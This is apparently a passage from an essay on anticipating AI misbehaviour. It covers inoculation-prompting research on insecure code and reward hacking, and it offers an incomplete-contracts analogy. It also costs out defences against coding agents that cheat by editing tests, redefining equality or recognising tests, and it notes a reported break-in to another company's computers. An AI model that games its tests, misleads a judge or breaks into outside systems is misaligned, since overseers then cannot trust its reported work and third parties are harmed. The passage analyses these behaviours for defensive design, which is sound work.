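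How specifically the prompt is worded may also determine which behaviors the training removes. When Tan and colleagues inoculated models with the general prompt, the models became much less malicious but kept writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt was aimed at malice rather than at the code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt works better as inoculation if it brings out the bad behavior more strongly before training. A developer can therefore test several wordings on the model before training, from broad to narrow, and keep the one that brings out the behavior most strongly.

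The evidence that inoculation prompting prevents reward hacking is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with a line pointing to a loophole exploited it nearly every time, but almost never once the line was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), however, cites work showing that the method gives only partial protection when models learn to hack through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has nevertheless used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

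The behavior may also persist under prompts that nobody thinks to test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil" inoculation prompt and still misbehaved under harmless prompts that did not resemble it. A test that only removed the inoculation prompt would have missed this.

### Contracts for events nobody can describe

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Two firms signing a contract cannot describe everything that may happen before delivery. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proved in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that, under certain conditions, firms that can forecast their possible gains and losses, and the probability of each, can do as well as if they had been able to describe the events in advance.

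The idea is to leave the description until later and give both sides a reason to be honest when the time comes. Suppose a buyer orders a machine part that nobody can yet describe. Both firms know that it will turn out to be worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and they want the price to match. They will both see which it is, but a court will not be able to tell. A simple contract could work like this:

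1. The buyer announces the value and pays that price, unless the buyer says 10 and the seller objects.
2. If the seller objects, the buyer pays a fine of 5 and may buy the part for 12.
3. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale, and the seller also pays a fine of 5.

If the part is worth 14 and the buyer says 10, the seller will object and collect a total of 17 from the buyer, who would have done better to tell the truth. If the part is worth 10, the buyer would refuse to pay 12, so the seller has no reason to object. Both firms are therefore honest, and the contract doesn't have to describe the part.

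The theorem needs strong assumptions. The parties must forecast their payoffs correctly, and both must observe what happened. They must be able to commit to the procedure, including fines that both might later prefer to cancel. If they can renegotiate, the theorem needs further conditions. The best contract must also treat two events alike whenever their payoffs are the same.

For a designer, the size and probability of a loss can matter more than its description. A designer who knows how much damage an agent could do can limit its access without listing exploits. Gomez's reporting tool resembles the contract in that it lets the agent describe a defect when it finds one.

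But the main assumptions behind the comparison don't hold. Designers often misjudge the payoff itself, as OpenAI's team did in assuming that the CoastRunners score would reflect progress in the race. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw fewer causes also thought a breakdown less likely, so forgetting an exploit may lower a designer's estimate of the total loss. Designers also may not see what happened, as when the judge believed the story about backward compatibility. The contract also relies on a seller who profits from exposing a lie, but an agent that games its reward usually gains by keeping quiet. A developer could reward a second model for objecting, but that model would have to recognize the hack.

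### When to stop dividing

Designers can't rely on payoffs alone, so they need some description of what may go wrong. A sensible rule is to split a category further only if the split would change a check, a fix or a probability that matters. This rule applies the action standard for foresight to each split.

Suppose a company plans to give an agent 1,000 programming tasks and expects it to cheat on the tests in 100 of them. Each cheat costs $100 to repair, or $10,000 in all. Making the tests read-only costs $500 and stops only cheats that edit the tests. Hiding the tests costs $5,000 because the agent will solve fewer tasks, and we assume for simplicity that it stops all cheating.

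These amounts are invented, but the choice is realistic. On one set of tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 spread theirs over all four techniques. Suppose the company thinks its agent is equally likely to follow either pattern.

| Share of cheats that edit the tests | Total cost with read-only tests | Total cost with hidden tests |
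|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 25% | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Unknown, each equally likely | $5,250 on average | $5,000 |

If the company treats "cheats on tests" as one category, it should hide the tests and pay $5,000. If it first finds out which type of agent it has, it will pay $2,500 half the time and $5,000 the other half, or $3,750 on average. Dividing the category into "edits the tests" and "cheats in some other way" is therefore worth up to $1,250, which might cover the cost of reading transcripts from a trial run.

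The company should not divide "some other way" further into redefining equality, counting calls and recognizing particular tests. Read-only files stop none of these and hidden tests stop all of them, so their shares can't affect the choice. The division would become useful if someone offered a $200 scanner for redefined equality. With an agent that mostly edits tests, 20 cheats would remain after the files became read-only, and the scanner would pay for itself if it caught more than two of them.

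A rare case can deserve its own entry because it is expensive. Suppose one cheat in 1,000 involves breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, and costs $2 million. With 100 expected cheats, the expected loss is $200,000, or 20 times the cost of repairing all the others. The company should separate this case from ordinary cheating and pay to isolate the agent from outside networks. Dividing the break-ins further, by the software flaw the agent might use, is useful only if it changes how the company isolates the agent or which flaws it fixes first.
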